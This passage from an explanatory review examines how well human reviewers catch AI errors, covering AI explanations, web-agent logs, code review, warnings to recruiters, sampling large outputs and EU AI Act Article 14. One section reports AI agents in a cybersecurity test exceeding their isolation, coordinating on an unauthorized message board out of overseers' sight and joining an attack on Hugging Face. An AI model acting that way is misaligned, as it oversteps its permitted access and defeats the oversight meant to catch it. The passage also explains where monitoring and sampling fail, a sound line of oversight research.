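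This is partly because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look plausible. How they obtained the sources may also matter. They asked an AI search engine why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't, and randomly picked three of the links it returned. The pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but participants who checked a wrong answer were reading pages that an AI system had found when asked to justify it. A model usually influences which pages are cited, even though it doesn't write them. Kim and colleagues did not test how much this matters, which could be done by comparing these links with pages chosen by a person who hadn't seen the answer.

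People were more likely to reject a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants were right 30% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 17% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had such a contradiction, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Even so, about 70% of people accepted an answer that the figures on their screen contradicted. This looks like another case of people looking at information without taking it in, although some may not have read that far. Contradictions are also an unreliable safeguard, because a model that writes more coherently will produce fewer of them without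 necessarily being right more often.

### Checking what an agent did

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined agents' logs from 96 web tasks. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps per task, but two researchers judged that only about three were needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest were steps such as loading a home page, retrying a failed search or following a path that the agent later abandoned.

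They then built HANSEL, which uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages. It shows them as live web pages with the agent's search terms and filters still in place, and highlights the evidence in red. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers from an agent, half of them wrong. Participants used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary list of source links for the other four, and could open the full log in both cases. They had five minutes per task and had to submit the right answer, which is harder than just saying the agent was wrong.

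People corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with only links and a log, a difference that could easily be chance. HANSEL did make them faster (130 seconds instead of 168 on tasks they got right) and more confident (6.1 instead of 4.8 on a seven-point scale). With only links and a log, they often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser, while in half of the correct HANSEL trials they never left the tool. Repeating the task is slow, but it gives a more independent check than inspecting the pages the agent chose.

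Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar rise in confidence. In their last experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company judged eight answers from a web agent, half of them wrong. For some answers, they had only the agent's log and screenshots. For the others, they also had a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with each item linked to the matching place in the log. Accuracy was 77% with these additions and 73% without them. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition, and that the entire difference came from two right answers they rejected when they had only the log and screenshots. With the additions, they found errors in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 out of seven.

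The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence, because its green ticks look to a reviewer like independent confirmation of the log. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but deliberately copied the agent's mistakes, so any requirement wrongly recorded as met in the log also got a tick. This was realistic, since software that builds a checklist from a log would reproduce the log's errors.

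An earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarizing the log. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format had its own tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but a reasonable process doesn't show that the agent read the right price off the page.

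Reviewers can also reject right answers. Suppose the AI is right on a share r of its outputs, and reviewers catch a share c of its errors but reject a share f of its right answers. Review then produces more right decisions than accepting everything as long as

(1 − r) × c > r × f, or r < c / (c + f)

| What reviewers saw | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Review helps if the AI is right less than |
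|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: explanation | 17% | 22% | 44% of the time |
| Kim and colleagues: sources | 32% | 27% | 54% |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 53% |
| Zhang and colleagues: source links and log | 61% | 11% | 85% |
| Zhang and colleagues: selected pages and log | 68% | 4% | 95% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: log | 54% | 8% | 87% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: log with checklist | 54% | 0% | 100% |

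The figures for web agents are rough, since each percentage comes from only 24 or 28 answers. The 95% depends on a single right answer that somebody misjudged. Kim and colleagues chose hard questions, so their figures would be a poor guide to everyday use. The table also assumes that reviewers would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, and it counts both kinds of mistake equally, though rejecting a right answer may only mean running the agent again, while accepting a wrong one could mean paying for the wrong flat.

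With those reservations, the table suggests that review becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. Zhang and colleagues used logs from agents that completed only about 40% of the benchmark tasks, so almost any review was worthwhile. If an agent were right 97% of the time, reviewers who rejected one in ten of its right answers would lower overall accuracy even if they caught every error.

All these reviewers knew they were in a study. Participants in Kim's think-aloud sessions, where a researcher was present, opened sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. People checking an agent's work at their own desks may well look at sources less often than participants in a laboratory.

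### Code and other work done in steps

Studies of AI-written code seem to describe how programmers check it more often than they count the errors programmers miss. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. It also cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output. Another study it cites, on agents that operate a computer, found that the method of oversight had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on how well they could correct them.

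Programmers have one advantage over radiologists, which is that they can run the program they are reviewing. A failing test is strong evidence of an error and takes little time to read. But if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, and the tests may pass even though the code is wrong. A programmer can also read every new line and still not notice that the agent left out a requirement, because nothing in the code shows that it is missing.

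Some errors show up only in the record of the work. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) points out that a mistake can be easy to see at the step where an agent makes it but invisible in the finished result. If an agent drops 40 rows while cleaning a table, the total at the bottom will still look normal. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) cites work by Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra on a class of agent failures that can be found only by inspecting the log. The log makes such errors visible, which is one of the four steps needed to catch them, but it does not ensure that anyone reads it.

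### Telling reviewers to be careful

The simplest way to get people to look at the raw data is to tell them that the system makes mistakes. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested this in *Check the box!* (2023) with 93 people, mostly students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated a third because it did not recognize the academic title "Magister". The overview did not show these errors, but participants could find them by opening the applicants' details.

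One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. Within each group, half saw a single percentage score for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

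The warning had some effect on checking. In the first task, people who had read it opened 15 detailed pages on average, compared with eight in the basic group. They did not make better choices, picking 4.4 suitable applicants out of five in both tasks, while the basic group picked 4.1 and then 4.5. These scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. Telling people that they were responsible made no clear difference to their checking or choices.

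People who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.34 in the two tasks. This doesn't show that opening pages improved their choices, because conscientious people may both open more pages and judge better. The warned group also rated their decisions more highly. Half of the rating questionnaire asked whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard's assessments, so the higher ratings may reflect effort more than a belief that they had chosen well.

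The single score saved time on the overview page, where people spent 106 seconds instead of 181 in the first task. It did not change how many pages they opened or how well they chose. These results don't support the recommendation in the paper's abstract to use less aggregated data to improve decisions. The comparison also provides little evidence about raw data, because the score and the three ratings were both the AI's judgements and everyone had the same access to the applicants' details.

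More recent proposals rely less on instructions. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest tools that add friction to make people reflect before accepting a recommendation. Lehle and Kaesmayr go further and would build certain human decisions into the procedure. In their example, a language model cannot start sorting interview transcripts into categories until a person has approved the categories and recorded that approval. Neither paper tests its proposal. Training that exposes people to the system's real errors worked better than warnings for the students in the simulated life-support system, and would be fairly easy to try with language models. Another option is to have recruiters judge applicants before they see the ranking. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Langer and colleagues in which people who worked in that order were more satisfied with their decisions, but this does not show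 that they caught more errors.

### More output than anyone can read

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. At 20 seconds per item, one person would need almost 390 hours to read them all, or about ten weeks of full-time work. Although the raw data existed, no individual could have checked it during the attack.

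A reviewer with an afternoon to spare could read a random sample. If a share p of the messages reveals a problem and the reviewer recognizes every such message, then

chance of finding at least one in a sample of n = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A reviewer who reads 300 messages, which would take an hour and 40 minutes, has a 95% chance of finding a revealing one if one message in a hundred is revealing. If only seven of the 70,000 are, the chance is about 3%, and the reviewer would have to read more than 24,000 messages to raise it to 95%. A modest sample might well expose an attack that involves hundreds of agents, since it probably leaves many traces, but would almost certainly miss a single agent that copies a password once. The formula also assumes that the reviewer will recognize a revealing message, but a message taken out of its conversation can be hard to interpret.

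The alternative is to let software choose what people read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a system that picks out the decisions in a software agent's work that the user should check. Its test material, prepared with the help of AI tools and checked by human reviewers, includes requirements the agent left out and substitutions that change what the code means. HANSEL similarly picks out web pages that contain evidence. Measured against human annotators' choices, it found 86% of these pages, and 80% of the pages it picked were correct.

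By that measure, HANSEL leaves out about one relevant page in seven. Its users could still open the full log, but with 70,000 messages, reviewers in practice see only the selection. The drone that transmitted only 16 image crops per frame had the same limitation.

The selector may also make mistakes on the same pages as the agent, especially if both use the same language model. In an invented example, a selector passes on 86% of the pages that reveal an error, and the reviewer recognizes 60% of those errors, so together they catch 52%. If the selector tends to misread the pages that misled the agent, it might pass on only 43% of the revealing pages, which would reduce the share of errors caught to 26%. The reviewer could not tell from the screen that this had happened. This is another case of correlated errors, but here the selection of evidence is correlated with the agent's mistakes even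 though the reviewer is independent. None of these studies measured how often an agent and a selector fail together.

AI-generated highlights raise a similar concern. Ten of HANSEL's 14 users said that the highlights helped direct their attention to the relevant evidence, which is useful as long as the system has highlighted the right evidence. In the experiment with chocolate moulds, people looked at a fault less often when the highlight was somewhere else. The same may happen with text, but the text studies didn't track readers' eyes. There are hints of it in Zhang and colleagues' study, where some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted its answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

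Reviewers depend less on the AI's selection if they also read a random sample of the messages it did not flag. If a sample of 300 shows no problems, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged messages have one. Among 70,000 unflagged messages, almost 700 could still have problems. Random sampling is therefore useful for discovering that a selector is poor, but not for finding rare events. Fixed rules, such as an alert whenever an agent contacts an address outside its test environment, are more promising for events that are rare and serious. Software separate from the agent can apply such a rule to every action, regardless of the reasons the agent gives.

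The volume of outputs also affects who is to blame for a missed error. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if people had no reasonable chance to verify an output, their mistakes are not automation bias. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli military system that proposed targets during the war in Gaza. They cite evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target, and they regard the resulting errors as wrongful use of the system.

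### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

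The article explicitly mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. The evidence so far suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard, since warnings were not enough for Kupfer's recruiters or for the students using the simulated life-support system.

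Article 14 does not specifically require that overseers see the raw data, or set a share of errors they must catch. Lehle and Kaesmayr note that it leaves the concrete design to the companies that supply and use the systems. A recruitment dashboard that showed only a percentage score would be hard to reconcile with the duty to let people interpret its output and spot anomalies. But adding a link to each application might satisfy the article's wording, even if recruiters never clicked on it.

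*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.
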